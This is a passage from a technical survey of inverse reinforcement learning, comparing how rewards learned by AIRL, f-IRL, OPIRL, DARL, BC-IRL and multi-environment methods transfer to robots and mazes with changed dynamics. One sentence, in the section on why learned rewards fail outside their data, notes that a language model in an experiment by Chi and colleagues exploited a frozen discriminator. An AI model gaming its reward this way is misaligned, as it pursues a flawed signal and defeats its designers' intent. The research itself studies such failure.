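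This proof assumes that the expert maximizes reward with no entropy bonus while the learner has one. In the theory behind AIRL, both have the same bonus, and the extra term cancels. Fu and colleagues' proof of Theorem 5.1 uses the entropy-regularized objective, although Zhang and colleagues write that the theorem rests on the standard one. The reward AIRL gives the policy, f − log π, also contains an entropy bonus, whichever algorithm trains the policy. In the 2017 maze, where the reward transferred almost perfectly, Fu and colleagues trained with an entropy weight of 1.0. A bonus alone is therefore unlikely to explain the failure.

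In the later paper, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou dropped this explanation and blamed the reuse of old experience. Correcting for the difference between the old and current policies means multiplying each update by a ratio of their action probabilities. This ratio adds variance, which they argue disturbs the recovery of the reward. But standard SAC does not use such ratios, so the calculation does not directly apply to the algorithm that failed.

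An algorithm that reuses old experience but has no entropy bonus could help distinguish between the two explanations. Zhang and colleagues tried one, TD3, in the first paper. Its returns in the source maze varied so much from run to run that it did not imitate the expert reliably, and they did not test its rewards in a changed environment.

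## Later reward-inferring methods and how well their rewards transferred

AIRL's training constrains the reward only in states that the expert or the learner visited, and a new policy in a changed environment may reach other states. AIRL can also take millions of practice steps. Later methods try to learn a reward in fewer steps or make it more reliable when the environment changes. The papers on these methods mostly compare a re-optimized policy with a frozen one, as Fu and colleagues did.

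### Separating the reward from the discriminator

In AIRL, the reward is a component of the discriminator. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, make it a separate network, r(s), and adjust it until a policy trained on it visits each state as often as the expert does. The comparison ignores actions. One iteration has three steps:

1. A policy trains on the current reward with SAC and produces trajectories.
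2. A discriminator learns to separate the states in these trajectories from the expert's. Its output gives an estimate of ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s), the ratio of the expert's visits to the learner's.
3. The algorithm changes the reward to reduce the divergence between the two state distributions.

For the third step, Ni and colleagues derive the gradient of the divergence with respect to the reward's parameters:

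(1/αT) cov(Σ h(ρ_E(s_t)/ρ_π(s_t)), Σ ∇r(s_t)).

Both sums run over a trajectory of length T, the covariance is taken over the learner's trajectories, and α is the weight of the entropy bonus. The function h depends on the chosen divergence but is always decreasing. For forward KL, h(u) = −u. Moving against this gradient raises the reward on trajectories through states that the expert visits more often than the learner.

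When the two distributions match, the ratio is 1 everywhere, the covariance is zero and the updates stop. GAIL has no useful reward left at this point because its reward comes from the discriminator, but f-IRL's reward network keeps the result of all the earlier updates. Ni and colleagues checked this by training new policies from scratch in the source environments. With one expert trajectory per task, these policies reached 82% to 102% of the expert's return on four simulated robots.

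Because f-IRL compares only states, it does not need a second network like AIRL's h to absorb the shaping term. Its transfer guarantee still depends on AIRL's Theorem 5.1, so it also assumes that the true reward depends only on the state and that the environment is decomposable.

On the ant with two disabled legs, a policy retrained on the f-IRL reward scored 141.1, or 45% of the 315.5 that Ni and colleagues list for the true reward. AIRL's original reward had reached 41%. MaxEnt IRL, an older method that looks for the reward under which the expert's trajectories are most probable, scored 145.5 in the same test. Matching the state distribution, as f-IRL does, therefore seems to have added little.

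The comparison is also loose. The scores listed for AIRL and the true reward are identical to the 2017 scores, and the −29.9 listed for GAIL's frozen policy is its 2017 score in the maze, not on the ant. Ni and colleagues probably copied these numbers, in which case the baselines come from TRPO and the new results from SAC.

### Training the reward on old experience

*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020) keeps AIRL's discriminator but stores all of the learner's experience in a replay buffer and trains the policy with SAC. As in the buffered version of GAIL, the discriminator therefore keeps training on the learner's poor early behavior. A new policy in the target environment is likely to behave similarly at first.

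Arnob also trained the source policy on the reward g alone, a change that matters for transfer. AIRL trains its policy on f − log π, which includes the shaping terms, so g doesn't have to train a policy by itself until it is used in the target. In theory, training on g alone does not make the source policy worse, since shaping does not affect the best policy in the source and SAC adds its own entropy bonus. Training on g alone gave the best imitation of four variants in a comparison on one ant with a single random seed. Arnob's algorithm also learns a reward for the state after an episode ends, which AIRL leaves out.

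In the maze with the moved opening, the retrained policy reached the target, but performance varied widely between runs. Retraining failed on the ant with disabled legs, although the task was learnable, since a policy trained on the true reward scored 1,089. Arnob suggests that the particular leg lengths in this test may have favored the original AIRL experiment, but did not test other bodies.

Hoshino, Ota and colleagues (2021), in *OPIRL*, give the use of old experience a firmer basis. DAC, the off-policy version of GAIL, trains on old data without correcting for the fact that earlier policies produced it. OPIRL starts from the identity

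KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) = E_π[log(ρ_R/ρ_E)] + KL(ρ_π‖ρ_R),

where ρ_R is the distribution of state-action pairs in the buffer. A discriminator trained on the expert's data and the buffer can estimate the log ratio. Hoshino and colleagues replace the last term with an upper bound, and then rewrite the objective so that it needs only starting states and samples from the buffer. They also add a behavior cloning term that pushes the policy toward the expert's action, but only where the learned Q function rates that action at least as highly as the policy's own.

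Hoshino and colleagues tested transfer in the maze and on two altered ants. The table shows average returns over five runs in the target environments.

| Method | What carries over | Maze | Ant with doubled legs | Ant with shortened front legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAC | Frozen policy | −32.1 | −4.1 | −39.4 |
| OPOLO (off-policy imitation) | Frozen policy | −36.0 | −23.5 | −47.2 |
| AIRL | Reward | −44.4 | −42.8 | −9.1 |
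| f-IRL | Reward | −120.0 | 554.4 | 463.1 |
| OPIRL | Reward | −14.4 | 2,024.1 | 621.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | True reward | −8.4 | 5,419.4 | 729.9 |

OPIRL's reward did best in all three environments. In the maze, it closed about three quarters of the gap between the frozen DAC policy and a policy trained on the true reward. On the ant with shortened legs, it reached 85% of the true-reward score, with a standard deviation of only 5. With doubled legs, it averaged only 37% of the true-reward score, and the standard deviation was 1,434, so some runs must have done far better than others.

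The paper writes OPIRL's reward as r(s,a), a function of both state and action. If the experiments used that form, AIRL's uniqueness theorem does not cover them, and some other property of the method kept the reward from encoding the old dynamics.

AIRL did worse in this maze than the frozen policies, so its near-perfect maze result from 2017 did not recur. Too little training is a likely reason, and Hoshino and colleagues name too few interactions as one cause. They allowed one million steps for imitation in the source tasks and describe training the rewards for transfer for only 500,000, to avoid overfitting to the current policy. When Zhang and colleagues obtained good maze transfer from AIRL with PPO, they used rewards saved after 4 to 5 million steps. Hoshino and colleagues' AIRL runs also failed to imitate the expert on most of the standard tasks within a million steps, even with 16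 trajectories. If a reward cannot reproduce the expert in the source task, its transfer results are weak evidence of whether a well-trained AIRL reward would transfer.

### Limiting what the discriminator can see

Luo and colleagues wanted a reward that can depend on actions without encoding the source dynamics. A shaping term in a reward that depends on actions has to contain a prediction of the next state, so they designed their method, DARL, to withhold the information needed for that prediction from the discriminator.

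One network encodes the state and another encodes the action, and the discriminator receives only these two encodings. Another network learns to predict the next state from them. The encoders are trained to make this network assign the true next state no higher probability than a state drawn from elsewhere in the data. This reduces an upper bound on the mutual information between the encodings and the next state, which measures how much the encodings reveal about that state.

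In the two-door example, encodings that hide whether the agent will reach G also hide which door it chose, so the reward can no longer favor the left door, as intended. But S and G also lead to different next states. If the encodings revealed nothing about the next state, S and G would be indistinguishable, and the reward could not favor G either. The penalty on mutual information must therefore be strong enough to remove the shaping but weak enough to preserve the goal. Luo and colleagues used weights from 0.0003 on two of their robots to 1.0 on the ant, and found that results depended heavily on the weight. A designer without the true reward would have no obvious way to choose it.

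Luo and colleagues observed forgetting in GAIL's discriminator. To counter it, they save a copy of the discriminator every five iterations and average the rewards from all the copies.

DARL was tested on four simulated robots, with gravity chosen at random for each trajectory from 20 values between 5.3 and 18 m/s² (Earth's is 9.8). The DARL reward agreed with the true reward on whether the policy had improved in 91% to 94% of policy updates, compared with 29% to 61% for state-only AIRL. However, each reward was evaluated on the sequence of policies trained with it, so the two methods were not tested on the same policy updates.

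New policies trained on the DARL reward earned returns close to those of policies trained on the true reward. GAIL's frozen policy also did well, which suggests that much of the old gait still worked. When Luo and colleagues also changed the joint damping, DARL earned far lower returns than the frozen policy on the ant. They suggest that the ant's many state and action variables make it harder to filter out the dynamics.

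*Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (Gui and Doshi, 2025) uses demonstrations from two source environments to learn which details to ignore. For example, two ants with different pairs of disabled legs move their legs differently, but their torsos move in much the same way. The method compresses states from both environments with a shared encoder and reconstructs them with a separate decoder for each environment. A discriminator compares the experts with the learners on the compressed states, and its scores train a state-only reward through an update similar to f-IRL's.

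They then trained a new policy on this reward for an ant with a third pair of legs disabled. The new policy reached 87% of the best policy's score on that ant, compared with 47% for f-IRL and 28% for AIRL. I2L, an imitation method designed for mismatched dynamics, reached 77%.

Transfer from two partly disabled HalfCheetah robots to a healthy one was weaker. The healthy robot scored 4,746, which is 63% of the best healthy policy's 7,590 and not much more than the roughly 4,400 that the method achieved on each disabled robot. Gui and Doshi explain that the reward focuses on the torso and does not encourage coordinated leg movement. The slower experts may also have contributed, because the reward was trained to reproduce the states they visited, and those states give no evidence that a higher speed would be better.

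Gui and Doshi prove that the reward transfers if, in the compressed state space, both the best target policy and the retrained policy visit states about as often as the source experts do. This follows from the triangle inequality, since two distributions that are both close to a third are close to each other. But a designer cannot check the condition on the retrained policy before trying the transfer.

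### Why a learned reward can fail outside its training data

A neural reward function assigns a value to every possible state, but training constrains those values only near the states in its data, and the rest are extrapolated. Re-optimizing a policy makes the errors worse because it maximizes reward and therefore favors states whose reward is overestimated.

Suppose the true reward is 1 for reaching a goal once and 0 everywhere else, and the learned reward is right except in 100 unfamiliar states. If its errors there are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest positive error will be about 0.25 on average. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that can stay in the state with that error collects a discounted total of about 25, so it would ignore the goal even though the learned reward is nearly right everywhere.

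Adversarial training in the source environment corrects such mistakes. If the learner moves into a region where the reward is too high, the discriminator is trained on those states as examples of non-expert behavior and lowers their reward. After transfer, the reward is fixed, so these mistakes are no longer corrected. The language model in the experiment by Chi and colleagues exploited a frozen discriminator for the same reason, even though the dynamics had not changed.

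Changed dynamics also make unfamiliar states hard to avoid. An ant with doubled legs stands and moves differently from the one in the recordings, and the only route through the altered maze crosses an area the expert had no reason to enter. The theorems about unique rewards do not help here because they assume the learned reward fits exactly in every state. Extrapolation may also explain f-IRL's score of −120.0 in the maze. The frozen policies scored between −32 and −36, so the retrained policy must have done something much worse than stopping at the barrier.

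A learned reward can also fail by giving too little guidance. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with a point that moves in a plane toward a central goal. The four demonstrations started in the corners, and AIRL learned a reward that was high along the X they formed and low everywhere else. The reward peaked close to the goal, but new policies that started between the arms of the X had to find the peak by exploring. After 5 million practice steps, these policies ended at an average squared distance of 0.53 from the goal. After 15 million steps, the distance was 0.08, the same as in the source.

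Szot and colleagues attribute this shape to the maximum-entropy objective behind AIRL and f-IRL, which raises the reward of the expert's states relative to others. Their own method judges a reward by the policy it trains. If ψ stands for the parameters of the reward and θ(ψ) for the policy parameters after an update on that reward, BC-IRL minimizes

E[(π_θ(ψ)(s) − a)²] over the expert's recorded states s and actions a.

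Each iteration updates the policy with PPO on the current reward, then measures how far the policy's actions are from the expert's (the cloning loss). The algorithm differentiates through the PPO update to find how changing the reward would have reduced this loss, and adjusts the reward accordingly. The cloning loss changes only the reward, and the policy still learns by trial and error. Because the policy explores beyond the demonstrations, the reward has to give it useful guidance there too.

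In the two-dimensional navigation task, BC-IRL learned a bowl-shaped reward around the goal, and new policies trained on it ended at a squared distance of 0.04 from the goal. With an obstacle in the way, BC-IRL's advantage over MaxEnt IRL mostly disappeared. BC-IRL scored 0.79, with an uncertainty of 0.65, and MaxEnt IRL scored 0.83.

Szot and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that reaches for a given point. The goals in the 100 demonstrations lay in a cube with 0.2-meter sides, and the test goals came from larger cubes. The table shows success rates.

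| Method | What carries over | Goals within 0.4 m cube | Goals within 0.55 m cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | Reward | 100% | 76% |
| AIRL | Reward | 94% | 34% |
| BC-IRL | Frozen policy | 70% | 48% |
| AIRL | Frozen policy | 57% | 38% |
| GAIL | Frozen policy | 58% | 37% |
| BC | Frozen policy | 56% | 35% |

At moderate distances, AIRL's reward was far more useful than any frozen policy. In the largest cube, with 21 times the volume of the original, training a new policy on AIRL's reward worked no better than keeping the cloned policy unchanged. The arm's dynamics were the same throughout, so this experiment isolates the effect of unfamiliar states and goals. A damaged arm would add a change in dynamics.

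BC-IRL needs no demonstration of the new goal, because the goal's position is part of the state. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019) introduces PEMIRL for tasks in which the goal is not given. PEMIRL learns from demonstrations of many related tasks, then infers a hidden context variable from a single demonstration of a new task. Both the reward and the policy take this variable as an input. The reward is meant to be independent of the dynamics, but because PEMIRL uses a demonstration of the new task, its problem differs from transferring a reward to a changed environment where no expert has acted.

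### Comparing the transfer results

Except in two rows, the table gives results as percentages of the score of a policy trained on the true reward or, for Gui and Doshi, of the best policy's score in the target. The maze row gives raw scores because percentages of negative scores would be misleading, and the last row gives success rates.

| Study | Target environment | After re-optimizing on the inferred reward | Frozen policy | Plain BC tested in target |
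|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | Ant, two legs disabled | MaxEnt IRL 46%, f-IRL 45%, AIRL 41% | Below zero | No |
| Hoshino and colleagues | Ant, shortened front legs | OPIRL 85%, f-IRL 63%, AIRL below zero | Below zero | No |
| Hoshino and colleagues | Ant, doubled legs | OPIRL 37%, f-IRL 10%, AIRL below zero | Below zero | No |
| Hoshino and colleagues | Maze, moved barrier | OPIRL −14.4, AIRL −44.4, f-IRL −120.0 (true reward −8.4) | −32.1 | No |
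| Arnob | Maze, moved opening | Reached the target, with high variance | Not reported | No |
| Arnob | Ant, two legs disabled | Failed | Not reported | No |
| Luo and colleagues | Four robots, varied gravity | DARL close to true reward | No better than DARL | No |
| Luo and colleagues | Ant, varied gravity and damping | DARL far below frozen policy | Better than DARL | No |
| Gui and Doshi | Ant, new pair of legs disabled | Abstracted states 87%, I2L 77%, f-IRL 47%, AIRL 28% | Not tested | No |
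| Gui and Doshi | HalfCheetah, healthy | Abstracted states 63%, I2L 59%, f-IRL 47%, AIRL 35% | Not tested | No |
| Szot and colleagues | Robot arm, distant goals (same dynamics) | BC-IRL 76%, AIRL 34% | GAIL 37%, BC 35% | Yes |

The frozen policies failed in every study that tested them in the altered maze or on an ant with altered legs. Fu and colleagues designed the original versions of these tests so that the old behavior would stop working. Under varied gravity, much of the old behavior still worked, and frozen policies did well, once beating a policy trained on the inferred reward by a wide margin. The table therefore doesn't show that copied behavior generally fails when dynamics change.

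Some inferred rewards worked almost as well as the true reward, while retraining on others gave worse results than not retraining. The same method could produce rewards at either extreme. f-IRL reached 63% on one altered ant and 10% on another, and it had the worst score of any method in the maze.

The ant percentages are hard to compare across studies because the true-reward score depends on the algorithm and how long it trained. For nominally the same ant with two weakened front legs, that score is 315.5 in the original AIRL study, 729.9 in the OPIRL study and 1,089 in Arnob's. f-IRL's score of 141.1 is 45% of the lowest figure and 13% of the highest. The three studies' true-reward scores for the maze are much closer, between −8.5 and −7.3.

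Among these studies, only Szot and colleagues ran plain behavior cloning in the target setting, and they did not change the dynamics. The direct evidence that clones fail in the altered mazes and ants still comes from the frozen clone that Zhang and colleagues tested. With 16 expert trajectories, Hoshino and colleagues' clone matched the expert on HalfCheetah and reached 89% of the expert's score on a standard ant, but they transferred only DAC and OPOLO, not the clone, to the altered bodies.

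## Learning from experts in several environments

Demonstrations from one expert leave the reward ambiguous, and AIRL deals with this by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. That assumption may be unnecessary when experts with the same reward are observed in several environments, because each environment's dynamics leave a different set of shaping terms undetermined.

In the two-door example, suppose the observer also sees an expert in the target layout, who goes right 92% of the time. Cao and colleagues' formula for the rewards that fit an expert then applies once in each layout, with values v in the source and w in the target.

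| Reward | According to the source expert | According to the target expert |
|---|---|---|
| r(S, left) | −0.008 + v(S) − 0.5 v(G) | −0.254 + 0.5 w(S) |
| r(S, right) | −0.254 + 0.5 v(S) | −0.008 + w(S) − 0.5 w(G) |
| r(G) | v(G) | w(G) |

Both columns describe the same reward, so each row gives an equation. Solving the three equations gives v = w and v(S) = v(G) − 0.492. If x is the reward for going left in S, the only rewards that fit both experts are

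r(S, left) = r(S, right) = x and r(G) = 2x + 1.

The state-only restriction led to the same family of rewards, but here the equal rewards for left and right follow from the demonstrations. If the expert simply liked the left door, demonstrations from both layouts would give a reward 0.246 higher for left than for right.

A reward in this example is a point in three-dimensional space, with one dimension for each row of the table. Each expert restricts the reward to a plane, because shaping can move the reward in two independent directions without changing that expert's behavior. The dynamics differ, so the two planes tilt differently and cross in a line. Moving along that line changes only x, which does not affect behavior in either layout.

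### The rank condition

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend this calculation to any pair of environments where the observer knows the experts' exact action probabilities. Write T, γ and π for the dynamics, discount factor and expert policy in one environment, and T′, γ′ and π′ for those in the other. Every state-action pair gives one equation:

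λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) = λ log π′(a|s) + w(s) − γ′ Σ T′(s′|s,a) w(s′).

With n states and k actions, there are nk equations for 2n unknown values. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to the reward never changes behavior when episodes do not end. The observer can therefore recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix of coefficients has rank 2n − 1. For a grid of 100 cells with four moves, the matrix for the 400 equations must have rank 199.

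Cao and colleagues had already proved an equivalent condition, but in a form that is hard to check. The rank depends only on the dynamics and the discount factors, so a designer can compute it before recording any demonstrations.

The environments do not have to differ much. Rolland and colleagues found that the condition holds for two versions of a 100-cell grid, one where a random move replaces the chosen one 20% of the time and one where this happens 40% of the time. It also held for all 100 random pairs of environments they generated with 18 states and five actions. Two experts in the same grid were enough if they discounted the future at different rates.

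However, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward if the state includes something they cannot influence, such as the weather. A bonus for sunny days would not change their behavior, so an observer could not tell whether the reward includes one. This ambiguity is harmless if the agent in the target environment cannot control the weather either.

Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a weaker condition for transfer to a particular target environment. Every reward that fits the observed experts transfers to the target if and only if observing another expert there would not narrow down the reward further. In a windy grid with 400 states, four experts who had faced different wind patterns were enough for optimal behavior under new wind patterns, although the reward remained ambiguous. In a model of corporate investment, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799, but the reward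 still transferred to an economy with far larger productivity shocks.

### A reversed reward that fits both experts

With a finite number of demonstrations, an observer knows the experts' policies only approximately. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour constructed an example in which this makes the rank condition nearly useless. It has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. The experts receive a reward of 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 0, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. They act in two environments:

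- In environment A, every action leads to state 0 with probability 0.75 and to state 1 otherwise.
- In environment B, every action leads to state 0 with probability 0.25, except that action 0 in state 0 does so with probability 0.25 + β.

The rank condition holds for any β above zero. But the actions in A all have the same effect, so the expert there chooses at random and would do the same if its reward were reversed, with −1 in state 1. In B, only the choice in state 0 matters, and it matters little when β is small. If β = 0.01, the expert picks the better action in state 0 about 50.2% of the time, while an expert with the reversed reward would pick it 49.8% of the time. It would take about 50,000 recorded choices in state 0 for this gap to reach two standard errors. With less data, an IRL algorithm could easily return the reversed reward.

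That reward does badly in a third environment, where Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report a loss of 4.81. This number matches an environment in which state 1 is permanent and an agent in state 0 can either stay or move to state 1. The best policy there moves with probability 79% at each step and collects about 16.2 in total, including the bonus for randomness. An agent with the reversed reward moves with probability 4%. (The transition law printed in the paper is slightly different and gives a loss of about 1.1.)

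### Principal angles between dynamics

The rank condition doesn't detect this problem because it tests only whether the two sets of shaping terms differ, not by how much. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the difference with principal angles, which generalize the angle between two lines or planes. The shaping terms of each environment form a subspace of the space of all rewards. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions perpendicular to the ones already chosen, until none are left.

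The smallest principal angle is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The second angle, θ₂, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds. In the two-door example, the planes for the two layouts cross at an angle of 44°. In the example with the reversed reward, θ₂ is only 0.36° when β = 0.01, so the two subspaces are almost parallel.

The theorem for two experts says that if both are within ε of optimal under the learned reward, then re-optimizing on that reward loses at most

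ε / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

of the true reward in any environment with the same states and actions. The constants η and σ depend on the entropy bonus, the discount factor and the size of the problem. For the same ε and constants, an angle of 0.36° gives a bound about 14,000 times as large as an angle of 44°.

With a single expert, the guarantee covers only targets that resemble the source. The loss in a target is at most

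(2/η) × max(2ε/σ, D² sin²(θ_max)),

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between source and target, and D is the largest distance between any two candidate rewards. The angle term remains even if the learned reward fits the expert perfectly. It is small if the transition probabilities have changed only slightly, so a reward learned from one expert should survive small changes in the dynamics. The probabilities can also change a lot without affecting the angle. If every action in environment A led to state 0 with probability 0.25 instead of 0.75, the shaping terms would be exactly the same.

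These bounds are too loose to use for deciding how much data to collect. With the usual entropy bonus, the bound for two experts contains the factor exp(2R/((1 − γ)λ)), where R is the largest possible reward. For γ = 0.9 and R = λ = 1, this factor alone is about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe their results as sufficient conditions for the worst case.

Their experiment supports the role of the angle. Two experts crossed a grid, one with a north wind and one with an east wind, and a stronger wind increased θ₂. The learned reward was then tested with a south wind, and in a calm grid where the effects of the four moves were swapped, like the doors. Transfer to both targets improved as the angle grew.

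### Environment design

A designer who can move walls or change a robot's load can decide where the expert gives its demonstrations. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner make this choice. The learner keeps a belief about the reward, in the form of a probability distribution over candidates R. It then shows the expert the environment T that attains

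max over T of min over π of E_R[V*(R,T) − V^π(R,T)].

The difference in brackets is what policy π loses in T if R is the true reward. The learner therefore picks the environment where it expects to lose the most even with the policy best suited to its current belief. A maze with no route to any goal scores close to zero, because every policy does equally badly there.

They tested this rule in a grid maze with three goal squares, worth 1 each, and lava squares worth −1. In a fixed maze, the expert always goes to the nearest goal, so the demonstrations contain no evidence about the other two. When the learner chose where to put the obstacles, it found all three goals after two demonstrations in each of three mazes. It did not find all three when the obstacles were placed randomly, partly because the expert could not solve some of those mazes.

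One layout was not enough because the expert always takes the closest option, as with the two cafés. Shaping does not explain this, since the reward in this maze depends only on the state. Moving the walls can therefore help even if the state-only assumption is correct.

For larger tasks, Kleine Buening and colleagues extended AIRL to several environments. Each environment has its own policy and discriminator. The discriminators share the reward g, but each has its own h for the state values in its environment. Because AIRL returns a single reward rather than a probability distribution over rewards, they also ran it separately on the demonstrations from each environment and treated the resulting rewards as equally likely candidates.

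The tests of this method, ED-AIRL, used a continuous maze with added walls and three simulated robots with altered gravity and body parts. Every method received 50 expert trajectories. For ED-AIRL, AIRL with randomly chosen environments, and RIME, these came from five environments, or ten for the maze. For the other methods, all 50 came from the unmodified environment. The table gives average scores in ten test environments not used for expert demonstrations, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100. The three AIRL variants trained a new policy in each test environment, while the other methods used the policies they had already learned, without further training.

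| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ED-AIRL | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| AIRL, random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| AIRL, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| RIME | −52 | 53 | −11 | −4 |
| GAIL | 17 | 34 | −6 | 110 |
| BC | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

ED-AIRL did better on all four tasks than AIRL trained on demonstrations from one environment. Giving AIRL more data from that same environment did not close the gap. In the maze task, AIRL's score in the environments available for demonstrations hardly changed as the number of trajectories grew, while ED-AIRL's rose to about 65 with 25 trajectories.

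The benefit of choosing the environments carefully is less clear. Careful choice helped in the maze and on Swimmer, but randomly chosen environments worked at least as well on Hopper and HalfCheetah, so most of the improvement on those two tasks came from the variety of environments.

The frozen policies did badly on most tasks except Hopper and Swimmer. On Hopper, RIME matched the reward learners without retraining. On Swimmer, the plain clone scored 130, almost twice as much as ED-AIRL, which re-optimized on an imperfect reward. The clone did well because the original swimming motion still worked with the altered bodies and gravity.

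### Active inverse reinforcement learning

Environment design had no guarantee on how many demonstrations it would need, and choosing an environment requires training many extra policies. Villin and colleagues address both problems with a rule for finding the environment where a demonstration would be most informative.

They measure information by how strongly the optimal policy in an environment would respond to a small change in the reward. If changing the reward in some direction would clearly change the expert's behavior, then demonstrations determine that part of the reward well. If the behavior would stay the same, as it does for shaping terms and for rewards in unreachable states, the demonstrations contain no evidence about it. Each round of the method has four steps:

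1. Estimate the reward from all the demonstrations so far.
2. For every available environment P, compute H_P, the matrix of second derivatives of the optimal value with respect to the reward's parameters. This is the information that P provides.
3. Compare H_P with H, the total information from the environments already used, and choose the P with the largest gain. In the theory, the gain is the largest eigenvalue of H^(−1/2) H_P H^(−1/2), computed over the directions about which the available environments provide information.
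4. Record new demonstrations in the chosen environment.

The second step reuses policies already computed during reward estimation, so the choice needs no extra training. The theory also requires a warm-up phase, in which the learner cycles through all the environments until its estimate is good enough to guide the choice.

The main theorem bounds the loss in any target environment P after n rounds with m demonstrations each. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss is at most

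d* d_U/(nm) + g⊥(P) B².

In the first term, d_U is the number of independent reward directions that the training environments reveal, and d* is a similar number that also accounts for random transitions. This term halves when the number of demonstrations doubles. It does not grow with the number of available environments, but the corresponding bound for visiting them in turn does.

The term g⊥(P)B² is a bias that more demonstrations from the same environments cannot reduce. B limits the size of the reward parameters, and g⊥(P) measures how much the best policy in the target depends on reward directions that none of the training environments reveals. Only a different set of environments can reduce the bias, which is zero if the training set covers every reward direction that matters in the target. An imperfect expert adds an error proportional to its suboptimality, and more data does not remove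 that error either.

Hao and colleagues reduce sampling error differently, for a learner with one source environment and one known target environment. They solve for the source reward and the target's action values together, rather than estimating the reward first and then planning with it. The joint solution cancels the main effect of one type of source error on the target. The method does not help choose among rewards that fit the expert equally well.

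### The test on 1,000 unseen environments

Villin and colleagues tested their method on small random environments with 20 states and five actions. The learner had ten training environments and received 100 demonstrations of 100 steps each. For the "uniformly diverse" training sets, they used a search procedure to try to make every pair of environments differ by a similar amount. In the "arbitrarily diverse" sets, some environments resembled each other and others were distinct.

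The table gives the loss in the worst of 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. Behavior cloning and RIME used a frozen policy. The other methods, apparently including GAIL, re-optimized on their learned reward in every new environment.

| Method | Source of demonstrations | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active IRL, no warm-up | Chosen by the learner | 2.86 | 12.63 |
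| Active IRL, with warm-up | In turn, then chosen | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | Chosen by the learner | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| IRL, environments in turn | All ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL | One environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL | One environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| BC | One environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| RIME | Several, at random | 4.91 | 24.47 |

Active IRL had the lowest loss on both kinds of training set. Surprisingly, when both methods learned from one environment, IRL did worse than behavior cloning, even though IRL planned a new policy for every target and the cloned policy never adapted.

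The two-door example suggests how this can happen. The algorithm starts from a reward of zero and never adjusts it in directions the expert's environment provides no information about. With one environment, it therefore tends toward the smallest reward that fits the expert. For the two-door expert, that reward is 0.095 for going left, −0.190 for going right and 0.048 in G. An agent that re-optimizes on it after the doors swap goes right only 2.7% of the time, compared with 8% for the clone. Planning does worse than cloning here because the agent can now collect the misplaced reward for the left door repeatedly.

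On the uniformly diverse sets, access to several environments made a larger difference than learning a reward. RIME's frozen policy lost 4.91, about a quarter of the loss from re-optimizing on a reward learned in one environment. On the arbitrarily diverse sets, RIME no longer had an advantage, and IRL that visited all ten environments in turn barely beat a policy cloned from a single environment. Most of the improvement on these sets came from choosing the environments.

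GAIL's loss of 96.06 fits the earlier evidence that its discriminator is a poor reward once training has ended.

The names of the training sets are somewhat misleading, since the average θ₂ between environments was only 0.03 radians (about 2°) in the uniformly diverse sets and 0.57 radians (33°) in the arbitrarily diverse ones. Every method still did better after training on the uniformly diverse sets, including the clone, which saw only one environment. The angles alone therefore do not explain the difference between the two columns. The search procedure redirected transitions to the starting state, which may have made the individual environments less informative.

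The table shows only the worst of 1,000 cases, so it does not show how the methods compare in a typical new environment. The losses are also small relative to the total score. An agent that acts at random gets about 8 over 100 steps from the randomness bonus alone, so the clone's loss of 0.15 to 0.20 is at most 2.5% of the best policy's score. However, that percentage understates the differences between methods, because any policy can get much of the total.

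The comparison is also not evidence against AIRL's approach of learning a state-only reward from one environment. Villin and colleagues drew the true reward for each state-action pair at random, which is the hardest case for learning from one environment. They let the learned reward depend on actions too, since a state-only reward would have been wrong there. In the 2017 maze, where the true reward depended only on the state, AIRL transferred almost perfectly from a single layout.

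In the other experiment, the learner could choose among 100 mazes of 49 cells, with three goals of unknown value. Without the warm-up, active IRL reached the same loss with 20 demonstrations as visiting the mazes in turn did with 100. The warm-up again made the results worse, so the theory seems too conservative on this point.

The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked all the goals, which environment design tends to avoid. An entropy-regularized expert wanders at random in such a maze, which shows that all the cells it can reach have the same reward. A person might search for an exit or give up, and an algorithm that interpreted this behavior as a preference for certain cells would learn the wrong reward. All the experts in these experiments were simulated and followed the assumed model exactly, and the learner knew the dynamics of every training environment. Villin and colleagues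 leave larger environments and neural reward functions to future work.

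## Retraining in the new environment and how much of the transfer it explains

Most published transfer tests use the learned reward for a new round of training or planning in the target environment, but test a copied policy without retraining it. Some of the advantage credited to the reward may therefore come from the extra training or planning.

### Who gets what

| What researchers test in the target | Demonstrations | Practice in source | Practice in target, or a model of it |
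|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | Yes | No | No |
| GAIL's policy | Yes | Yes | No |
| The policy AIRL trains in the source | Yes | Yes | No |
| AIRL's reward | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Like GAIL's policy, the policy that AIRL trains in the source environment does not adapt if it is moved to the target unchanged. AIRL's transfer results therefore come from its learned reward and from retraining a policy on that reward in the target environment.

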